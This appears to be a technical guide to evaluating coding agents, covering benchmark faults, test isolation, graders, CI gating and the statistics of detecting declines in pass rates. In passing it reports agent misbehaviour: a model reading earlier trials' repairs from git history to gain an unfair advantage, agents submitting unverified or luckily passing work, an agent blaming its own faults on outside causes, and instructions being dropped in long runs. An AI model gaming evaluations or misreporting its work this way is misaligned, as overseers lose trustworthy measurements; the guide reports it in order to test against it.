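The reference solution for the hidden tests is a stored repair that passes them. The assertion is checked against a stored transcript that includes a proper test run, which must pass, and a copy with that run removed, which must fail. Anthropic adds that when a strong model fails all of many trials, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

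A reference solution shows only that a task can be passed. Every task in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, came with one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* nevertheless estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Automated screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken, while panels of five engineers per task put the number at 249. Some tests required details that the prompt never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete work passed. In other tasks, the prompt left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI says the overly strict tests arose because developers had written them to confirm one particular change. Running a second correct solution, written differently from the first, would expose many such tests.

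The opposite case asks the agent a question instead of giving it a repair:

```
prompt: "Which file checks passwords at login? Change nothing."

assert no file changed
assert no command ran the test suite
```

Without a case in which the agent should not run the tests, a team could get a perfect score by making it run them in every session, and users would wait ten minutes for a one-line answer. Anthropic had this problem with web search in Claude.ai, where the model needed to search for the weather but not for who founded Apple. Finding the balance took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the evaluation. Schmid's *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* includes two such negative cases among 17 tests.

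A third useful variant switches off a service that the test command needs, so the command cannot run and the right ending is `escalate_to_human`. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends including tasks that test whether an agent can hold back, and cites an analysis of 1,750 trials in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. The analysis covers only 50 tasks and four models, but a suite in which `task_complete` is always the right ending could never detect an agent that submits work when it should hold back.

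### Keeping trials apart

A trial should begin with nothing left over from earlier trials. In some of its internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading work from previous trials in the git history, the record of past changes to the code. In the login example, an agent can copy yesterday's repair from the history. The score would then rise as the history filled up, although the agent hadn't improved.

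Shared conditions can lower scores too. If ten trials run on a machine with too little memory, all ten may fail because of that one problem, so the failures would not be independent evidence about the agent.

The workflow in *Continuous evals in CI* prevents several kinds of leak. For each test, it makes a temporary copy of the project as it stood before the original work began. It deletes the tests folder from that copy so that the agent can't find its grading rules, then copies in the instruction files under test. It grades using checks saved before any trial began.

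Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that context can also carry over between tests when one session runs several in a row, and its tool gives each test a separate agent. For agents that call outside services, Mastykarz (2026), a developer advocate at Microsoft, advises against testing on the live services, where trials cost money and can change real data. Google's evaluation service can intercept a tool call and return a prepared answer or an error, or delay the response, so a team can also test how the agent handles a failing service.

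Isolating a test shouldn't change the agent being tested. The guide for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, forbids tests that restrict the agent's core tools. Anthropic's sample workflow allows only reading, editing and `make test`. For the login failure, that restriction would make the agent look better than it is, because the only command it could run would be the one the test checks for.

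### Choosing graders

| Grader | Cost | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Little per trial, after the work of writing it | Seconds, or as long as the tests take | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form; passes faults that its tests don't cover |
| Model | A charge for every call | Usually seconds to minutes | Gives different grades on different runs; trusts a confident closing message |
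| Person | Highest, especially for experts | Hours to days | Disagrees with other experts; loses concentration |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever possible, with models where a question needs judgement, and sparingly with people to check the other two. Grading with code can also cost less. Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* lists no extra charge for it, whereas every judgement by a model costs the standard rate for a model call.

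Grading by code can be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among the reviewers. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to reviews, so the gap may be different for current agents.

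Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68%. A team that hires one expert to grade each trial would therefore see scores vary with the expert. Reducing that variation takes a lot of time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that its benchmark wrongly passes work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro.

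Model graders do better with specific questions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the log of its actions, using a list of ways such reports go wrong. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was prompted only to check whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" instead of guessing. A team still has to compare a judge with human graders before relying on it.

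For the login failure, code can do most of the grading. The log shows whether the tests ran, and the hidden tests show whether the login works. A model might grade the readability of the repair, but a good grade shouldn't make up for a missing test run. Anthropic also suggests partial credit for tasks with several components, which is useful for measuring progress, but a login that rejects empty passwords and accepts missing ones is still open to attackers.

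### Checking actions or checking results

Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman appear to disagree with Anthropic about what a test should examine. Mullen and Gunderman argue that teams run large end-to-end benchmarks, see the total score move by a few points and have no idea why. They recommend behavioural tests, which check small observable actions such as asking a question when a request is vague or running a validator after changing a build file. Anthropic writes that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than how it got there, and warns against checking that it followed particular steps in a particular order, because agents often find valid approaches that the designer didn't think of.

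An agent that skips the tests but happens to write a correct repair passes every check on the result, though the same approach may fail for the next user. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often agents succeed by luck. It compared each of 1,136 successful runs with a map of other successful runs on the same task, and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with faults such as blind retries or missing verification. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models, so two agents with similar pass rates could work very differently.

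The same study supports Anthropic's warning. Sahoo and colleagues merged at least five successful runs into each map because a single run could not show every valid way to solve a task. But part of their score still measures resemblance to earlier runs, so a sound but unusual approach could lose points and be classed as lucky. The 10.7% is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as a count of careless runs.

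In Mullen and Gunderman's sample test, the agent is asked for the weather in Mountain View and passes only if it calls the web search tool. An agent that got the forecast directly from a weather service would fail, although its answer would be just as current. The test would be fairer if it accepted any tool that reads live data.

The two positions overlap, since both accept a check for one necessary action and neither prescribes a complex task step by step. Mullen and Gunderman want strict assertions only for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks they recommend looser checks on the outcome, and they describe behavioural tests as a complement to end-to-end benchmarks. Anthropic suggests also grading the transcript once a coding task has tests for its result. In its customer refund example, the agent must call a tool that verifies the customer's identity.

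A grader should check for an action when skipping it is itself a failure. For example, refunding a customer without verifying them is a mistake even if the customer turns out to be genuine. The grader should check the order of actions only when the purpose of an action depends on it, as when the agent has to run the tests after its last edit. When several approaches are acceptable, as with the repair itself, the grader should check the result. In the login example, it should not require the agent to read the login file before searching for "password".

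For a similar reason, the login assertion checks the harness log instead of the agent's tool calls. If the team adds a hook that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop, the agent no longer needs to run them itself. A check limited to the agent's own calls would then report a failure, even though the hook ensures that the tests run.

Running both end-to-end and behavioural tests makes a changed score easier to explain. If the end-to-end score falls by three points while the share of trials in which the agent properly tests its code falls from 95% to 70%, the team can start by checking why the agent tests less often. Behavioural tests can't replace end-to-end tests, though, because an agent can test its code every time and still write poor code.

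### Reading transcripts and the CORE-Bench example

When a trial fails, the transcript shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. After Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini investigated the failures, the same model scored 95%.

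Anthropic attributes the rise to grading faults and a restrictive agent harness, without separating the two. The benchmark's own team reports the effect of each in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing the team's standard harness with Claude Code raised the score by about 36 points, from 42% to 78%. The team then corrected the benchmark by regrading eight answers as correct and removing one task whose data was no longer online, which added about 17 points and brought the score to 95%.

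The grading faults were small. One grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The team had run every task three times by hand and accepted answers within the range those runs implied. When all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, so the grader counted harmless rounding as an error. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable interpretations.

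The benchmark had these faults from the start, when the best agents scored about 20%. They mattered little while agents failed most tasks through their own mistakes, but they caused most of the remaining failures once a strong agent could do the work. A team should therefore reread the failures whenever it adopts a better model, even if nobody has changed the graders.

The effect of the harness also varied by model. Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher in the old harness than in Claude Code. This result led the benchmark's team to reconsider its assumption that one standard harness would allow a fair comparison of models.

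Transcripts can also reveal a failure that the suite doesn't yet test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined all 45 tasks that one agent failed on Terminal-Bench 4 and found that most of the trouble came at the end of the run, where the agent had no reliable way to verify that it was finished. In three runs, the agent noticed something wrong but blamed a cause outside its own work, such as a defect in its test setup. Each time, the grader later failed the work on the item the agent had dismissed. This failure needs its own task in the suite because the assertion for the login task wouldn't necessarily catch it. The project's own tests could pass while the agent ignored a warning from some other check.

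### Where the suite runs

Software teams usually have a continuous integration (CI) service, which runs checks automatically when somebody proposes a change. *Continuous evals in CI* shows how to add an agent's test suite to it. The suite runs when a proposed change modifies CLAUDE.md (Claude Code's equivalent of AGENTS.md), the agent's other settings or the tests themselves. It also runs every night.

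Anthropic illustrates this with an insurer. One line in CLAUDE.md forbids the agent to log full responses from the claims system, because they can hold personal data. An engineer deletes the line to shorten the file, which looks safe because a policy script already checks that fields marked as personal stay out of the logs. In the next run, the agent logs a whole response. The script passes because nobody had marked any of that response's fields as personal, but one free-text field contains a customer's phone number. A separate check on the log catches the number, and the proposed change fails. The case is invented, but it realistically shows how a one-line edit to an instruction file can cause harm in code that nobody has touched.

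The nightly run is needed because some changes never pass through the project's own review. The sample workflow installs Claude Code each time without fixing a version, so a nightly run will pick up any change the vendor has released. But a proposed edit may then fail the tests because of the vendor's update rather than the edit itself. Running the old and new instructions on the same day would show which change caused the failure.

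In the login example, the suite would run whenever someone edits AGENTS.md, changes a hook or tool, or selects a new model. It would also run once a night, even if nothing had changed. It does not need to run each time the agent changes the website, because the trial uses a stored copy of the code. The website's ordinary tests cover those changes.

### Which tests should block a change

Anthropic distinguishes between capability tests and regression tests. Capability tests measure what the agent can't yet do reliably, so they should start with a low pass rate. Regression tests cover what it already does and should pass nearly every time. Once the agent masters a capability task, it moves to the regression suite, where a failure suggests that something has broken. The capability suite then needs harder tasks. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its own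 tests were short, single-attempt problems that didn't show the model's gains on longer tasks.

Only stable tests are fit to block a change. Anthropic's sample workflow blocks a change unless every test passes, though Anthropic adds that a suite of 20 to 50 tests may need a lower threshold. If an agent passes each of 30 tasks 98% of the time, independently, all 30 will pass in only about 55% of runs. The workflow would then block nearly half of all harmless changes, and engineers would soon learn to ignore it. For this reason, Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking changes based on single runs. They recommend running tests in batches and tracking the pass rate over time.

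Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* gives every test one of three labels: ALWAYS_PASSES, USUALLY_PASSES or USUALLY_FAILS. A developer who writes a new test runs it at least three times and labels it USUALLY_PASSES. The project promotes the test only after nightly runs show that it is stable. According to a comment on a March 2026 change to Gemini CLI, only tests marked ALWAYS_PASSES run in CI.

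A reasonable division, based on how stable a test is and how much harm a failure would do, would be:

| Test | What a failure should do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of the harness's own code | Block the change |
| A mastered behavioural test with a stable record | Block the change if it fails again on a rerun |
| A test for serious harm, such as personal data in logs | Block the change until a person has read the transcript |
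| The pass rate of the regression suite as a whole | Require a review if it falls below a set threshold |
| Capability tests, new tests, model-graded quality, cost and running time | Go on a chart that somebody checks regularly |

Replaying recorded runs can move more tests into the first row. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records what the model and tools returned during a failed run. A test then feeds some of those records back while new harness code runs live, so it needs no model call and gives the same result every time. On six recorded failures, the tests failed with faulty code and passed with repaired code and harmless changes. That trial was small, and its model responses were simulated. Replay also can't show how a model would respond to a new instruction, because the model's answers come from the recording. It could confirm that a new hook stops an agent from finishing without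 a test run, but not that a new sentence in AGENTS.md makes the agent run the tests unprompted.

The login test would therefore start on the chart. If the agent passes it almost every night for several weeks, the team can let it block changes. Tests also move the other way. A Gemini CLI contributor, NTaylorMullen, moved a test of how the agent handles existing errors during validation from ALWAYS_PASSES to USUALLY_PASSES because its results varied too much. This reduced false alarms, and the project still tracks the test as a measure of quality. But according to the comment on the March change, CI will no longer detect a change that breaks a test with the weaker label. A decline then shows up only in the nightly pass rates, mixed in with the ordinary variation that led to the test's demotion.

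## Telling a real decline from chance

Pass rates vary from night to night even when the agent stays the same. The agent that passed the login task in nine out of ten trials in March passed it in six out of ten in April. If its true pass rate never changed, chance alone would divide those fifteen passes between the two months at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Before investigating a fall, a team needs to know how large a fall chance could produce and how many trials it takes to detect a decline of the size it cares about.

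### Why identical runs give different scores

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but the same input often still gives different outputs. This happens because servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

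Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They combined three models with two agent harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation.

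The runs usually diverged very early. For one model, the typical pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so a trivial difference can grow. In one pair of runs on the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

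Such differences can grow larger on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that the same model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another. It found the most variation on complex tasks that involved several applications. When *AgentLens* ran one agent five times on 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the noise in a score therefore comes from tasks that the agent passes only some of the time.

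### pass@k and pass^k

A single pass rate doesn't show whether an agent can be trusted to succeed repeatedly. Evaluators use two other measures for this. If an agent passes a task with probability *p* on each independent trial, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials passes

pass^k = p^k, the chance that all *k* trials pass.

With *p* = 75% and three trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is 0.75³ ≈ 42%. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that users expect to work every time. For example, pass@3 matters to a developer who can test three attempted repairs and keep the best one, while a customer who asks for a refund on three occasions needs the agent to succeed each time, which is what pass^3 measures.

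A team doesn't know *p*, and raising an observed pass rate to the power *k* tends to overstate pass^k. A better estimate comes from running *m* trials, counting the *c* that pass, and calculating the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only passes. That share is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *m*. With seven passes in ten trials, the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, whereas 0.7³ gives 34%. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k). For a whole suite, the team averages these estimates over the tasks.

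Bjarnason and colleagues' results show how much an agent's chance of success can vary between tasks. One agent passed 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt. It passed 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. So the agent could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which helps when comparing two versions.

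### The margin of error on a pass rate

Score each trial as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the true pass rate is *p*, the average result is *p*, and the variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging *n* independent trials divides the variance by *n*. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one, is the square root of that:

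SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of measurements land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For an agent with a pass rate of 58%, this gives:

| Trials | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 points | ±14 points |
| 350 | 2.6 points | ±5 points |
| 1,500 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

Comparing two versions is harder because both pass rates are uncertain. Suppose a change lowers the true rate from 58% to 55%. A drop of this size is realistic, since Anthropic traced a 3% fall on one evaluation to a prompt change in Claude Code. With *n* trials of each version, the standard error of the difference is √((0.58 × 0.42 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n).

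By the usual convention, the team calls a fall significant if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. A true fall of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because half of all measurements would come out smaller. For the test to catch it 80% of the time (80% power), the true fall has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 3 points gives *n* ≈ 4,300 trials of each version, which would take 86 days per version at 50 trials a day.

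Large effects need far fewer trials. Detecting a fall from 58% to 28% would take about 40 trials of each version, which supports Anthropic's advice that a few dozen tasks are enough early on. As the agent matures and changes have smaller effects, the same suite can no longer be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

### Comparing the same tasks before and after

The figure of 4,300 applies when every trial uses a new, randomly chosen task. Part of the uncertainty then comes from one version happening to get easier tasks. If both versions attempt the same tasks, that part cancels out.

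In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent averaged 63.5% over ten runs of the 500 tasks. The formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 2.2 points, but the ten scores had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points, so the same precision would take about a quarter of the trials. The median standard deviation across the twelve combinations was higher, at 1.5 points. At that level, four runs of the 500 tasks for each version would detect a 3-point fall with 80% power, using 2,000 trials per version instead of 4,300. By the same method, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each version and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

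If each version has run each task once, a team can compare them with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose results changed. Suppose the old version passes 290 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 275, a fall of 3 points. Thirty tasks went from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, each of those 45 tasks would be as likely to change in one direction as the other. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur about 4% of the time, so the fall is probably real. Comparing only the two totals would not have detected it, because 3 points is less than one standard error of the difference.

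If 55 tasks had got worse and 40 had got better, the score would have fallen by the same 3 points, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 15% of the time. A team that stores only total scores can't distinguish these cases, so it should keep the result of every task.

### Why a regression suite is more sensitive

Small declines are easier to detect in a regression suite because its pass rate is high. The variance of a single pass/fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. It is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as *p* approaches 100%. Over 100 trials, the standard error is 4.9 points at a pass rate of 58% but only 1 point at 99%.

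Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, the agent fails each one 1% of the time, and four or more failures in a run set off an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is about 2%. If the failure rate rises to 5%, lowering the pass rate from 99% to 95%, the chance of an alarm rises to about 74%. A 4-point fall is much harder to detect when the pass rate starts at 58%. With the same false-alarm rate, a single run of 100 trials would detect it only about one time in ten.

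An alarm threshold of one failure would raise a false alarm in 63% of runs with a healthy agent. The calculation assumes that trials fail independently, which they don't when they share a faulty machine.

A regression suite detects declines only on tasks the agent finds easy. An agent could get worse at difficult repairs and still pass all 100 tasks. A team that cares about difficult work also has to keep the harder suite, which takes more trials to tell a real decline from chance.

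### Repeated looks and false alarms

If an alarm has a 2% chance of going off falsely in each run, a nightly suite has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm over thirty nights and will average about seven a year. Testing many measures also makes false alarms more likely. A team that tracks twenty unrelated behaviours and tests each at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm every time it looks. Similarly, when a team tries many candidate prompts and keeps the one with the best score, that score tends to overstate how good the prompt is, because chance helped it win.

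One way to reduce false alarms is to rerun the suite after an alarm and act only if the second run also raises one. With nightly runs, this leaves about one false alarm every eight years. But if the failure rate really rises to 5%, both runs raise an alarm on only 55% of nights. The two runs also have to be independent, so a rerun on the same faulty server is only weak evidence of a real decline.

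Both rules discard information because the failure count restarts each night. Three failures on Monday and three more on Tuesday are more worrying than three failures once a fortnight, but neither pattern reaches the nightly threshold of four.

### A cumulative-sum test

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, carries evidence over from one trial to the next. The team first chooses a healthy failure rate and a failure rate it wants to detect, say 1% and 5%. It then keeps a running total. After each trial, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 5% than at 1%:

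- A failure adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61.
- A pass adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041, so it subtracts 0.041.

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold, here 4. If the total would drop below zero, the team sets it to zero. Otherwise a long healthy period would build up a large negative total that a later decline would have to cancel out before the alarm could go off.

| Result | Running total |
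|---|---|
| A long series of passes | 0 |
| Failure | 1.61 |
| 20 passes | 0.78 |
| Failure | 2.39 |
| 10 passes | 1.98 |
| Failure | 3.59 |
| 5 passes | 3.38 |
| Failure | 4.99, alarm |

This alarm goes off after three failures within about 20 trials or four within about 60, whether or not the failures fall on the same night.

With a true failure rate of 5%, the total rises on average by 0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041 per trial, so it should reach 4 after roughly 100 trials. The exact average is about 87, because the total can't go below zero and so some passes don't lower it in full. With a failure rate of 1%, the total tends to fall, but a cluster of failures still sets off a false alarm about once every 3,450 trials.

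A team that runs 100 trials a night gains little from the CUSUM. The four-failure rule detects the same decline in about 135 trials on average and gives fewer false alarms, about one every 5,400 trials. The CUSUM helps more when a team can run only ten trials a night. Four failures in ten trials would mean a sudden collapse rather than a slow decline, so a nightly threshold would be almost useless. The CUSUM would detect the rise to 5% in nine or ten nights and give a false alarm about once a year.

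Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 adds around 24 trials to the delay and makes false alarms two to three times rarer. The choice of rates also matters. With the rates used here, the total tends to fall whenever the true failure rate is below about 2.5%, so this version would be very slow to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The team should also shuffle the order of the tasks, because in a fixed order a few of the less reliable ones could run consecutively and together set off the alarm.

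### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

A CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen but doesn't rule them out. Sometimes a team wants a stronger guarantee. For example, after releasing a new version, it may want to check the results after every trial and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

A simple betting scheme can provide this, although an ordinary significance test can't. The team starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each failure and by 0.96 after each pass. These are the likelihood ratios the CUSUM uses before taking logarithms. If the true failure rate is still 1%, the multiplier averages exactly 1 (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596), so the score is like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long the game lasts. The team can therefore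 check the score as often as it likes and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. If the failure rate has been 5% since the release, reaching 20 takes about 73 trials on average, by the same rough division as before.

Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. Related methods produce a confidence interval that the team can update after every trial, but it has to be wider than an ordinary one to allow for the repeated checks.

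An anytime-valid test is slow to detect a decline that starts late, because its score has no floor and healthy results push it towards zero. After 1,000 trials at a 1% failure rate, a typical score is so small that a decline beginning then would take nearly 700 trials to detect. An anytime-valid test is therefore better for judging a release from its first day, and a CUSUM is better for watching an agent indefinitely. Both depend on knowing the healthy failure rate. If that rate was really 2% instead of 1%, the anytime-valid score would rise on average even without a decline, and the 5% limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

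### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It began these daily runs in response to Anthropic's September 2025 report on faults that had degraded Claude's answers. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), those faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. Partial faults are hard to see in an average. If a fault halved a 58% pass rate but affected only 16% of trials, the overall rate would fall by less than 5 points.

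In late January 2026, a user posted the tracker on Hacker News. According to the copy of the discussion on frontpage, the user reported a statistically significant fall of about 4% over the past month. Other users objected that the tracker's threshold for a single day was ±14 points, which made the daily figures nearly meaningless. Both were right, because a 4-point fall is well within the margin for one day's 50 trials but outside the ±2.5 points for a month's roughly 1,500 trials. The monthly result is less certain if the baseline itself came from a limited number of trials, because the baseline's error then has to be added.

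Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the agent harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. This fault can't account for the whole monthly fall, because it was live for at most three of the month's thirty daily runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points, it would have had to lower the score on those three days by an average of 40 points. The rest of the fall might be due to chance, an earlier change to Claude Code or a change in the service behind it. The tracker can't separate these because it always uses the latest Claude Code release, according to a MarginLab passage quoted in Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Using the latest release is sensible for detecting what users experience, but it makes the cause of a decline harder to find.

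Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would give 1,500 trials, making each day's result as precise as a month's. But the tracker's maker estimated that 50 tasks a day would cost $100–150 at API prices (the rate for direct access to the model). At that rate, Press's plan would cost at least $3,000 a day. A later version of the tracker, described in *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, prints the threshold beside each result, with values of ±13.8 points for a day, ±4.8 for a week and ±2.3 for 1,400 trials. It also records tokens, cost, running time and the number of tool calls, which might show that the agent is using more resources to get the same score.

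Repeating a fixed set of tasks is a good way to detect changes in the agent's performance on those tasks. The mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same, so results vary less from day to day than the formula for independent trials suggests. But 1,500 trials of 50 tasks still cover only 50 tasks, so they can't show whether the agent has become worse at work that the set leaves out. Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails help detect only large changes. That may be a limitation here, since OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, although MarginLab chose its own subset. A fixed public set also becomes less trustworthy over time, because later models may have been trained on its answers.

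### Noise from the test machines

Press also mentioned overloaded servers as a source of random variation. Some users replied that the tracker should detect slower or worse answers under load. Whether to count these faults depends on the purpose of the measurement. A customer wants to know about every fault that reaches them, while a team deciding whether to keep a new prompt needs to exclude faults unrelated to the prompt.

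The team's own machines can affect the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing cluster. Anthropic had been stopping any trial that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider allowed temporary excesses.

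Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. There were two separate effects:

- Up to three times the recommended resources, the rate of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway.
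- Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries, which works with generous limits and crashes under strict ones. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

So the memory limit partly determines which kind of agent does well. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its service, but it hasn't measured this formally.

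More trials don't remove errors caused by changes in the test setup. If a team moves its suite to smaller machines between two versions, 10,000 trials will show a highly significant decline in an agent that hasn't changed. This is measurement drift, and a significance test can't distinguish it from drift between versions. The best protection is to run the old and new versions side by side, on the same machines and at the same hours, in random order. The team should also count infrastructure errors separately, but it shouldn't just delete the crashed trials, because most would have been failures and removing them would raise the score.

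Anthropic recommends specifying two resource levels for each task: a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The two should be close enough that the gap doesn't change the score. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

### Detecting silent changes in hosted models

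Most teams rent their model from a provider, who can change it without notice. Running a full test suite to check for changes is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a project that monitored five hosted models with a standard benchmark until its maker stopped it after 40 days because of the cost.

Chauvin and colleagues' own method needs only a few very short answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that even at temperature 0 the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, these prompts become ever more sensitive to small changes, while prompts with one clearly most likely first token become useless. To find the ties, they send random short prompts three times each and keep those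 that produce different answers. They record 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compare three new answers with it.

A tied prompt has two equally likely answers, so three samples will all match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. The provider's public record confirmed one of the eight: Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per model per year.

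*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used the probabilities that some providers return with each token to check 189 hosted models every hour for over four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. These models can still change because the provider decides how to run them. Two providers declined to give details of the suspected changes, so most remain unconfirmed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for relays, services that pass requests on to a model.

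These methods detect a change without showing whether it made the model better or worse. A harmless software update could trigger one, and neither would detect a new system prompt in the agent harness, because the test requests go straight to the model. Some services also can't be tested this way. In a separate search of 131 hosted models, Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78%. They concentrated on inexpensive models, so the share may differ for the most capable ones. It makes sense for a team on a limited budget to run the cheap check every hour and pay for extra trials of the full suite on the days after the check detects a change.

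## Detecting drift within one long run

Every trial in a suite of short tasks begins with an empty history, so the suite can miss an agent that works well for an hour and then starts to ignore its instructions. Suppose the agent that repaired the login now gets a list of 150 repairs to the same website. AGENTS.md still has the instruction to run `make test` before reporting a repair as finished. The agent follows it for the first forty repairs, then less and less often, although nobody has changed the model, the harness or the file.

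When an agent stops following an instruction partway through a run, there are four likely causes. Later text may have buried the instruction, the harness may have dropped it while compressing the history, the agent may be copying its own earlier behaviour, or something in the code may conflict with the instruction. The right remedy depends on the cause.

### Buried instructions and imitation

Anthropic reports that context rot, the decline in a model's recall as its context grows, affects every model to some degree. An agent can lose track of a rule from the start of a session as file contents and test output accumulate after it. The context also includes the agent's own actions. If the agent has skipped the tests on ten repairs, its context contains ten examples of untested repairs, and language models tend to continue the patterns they are given.

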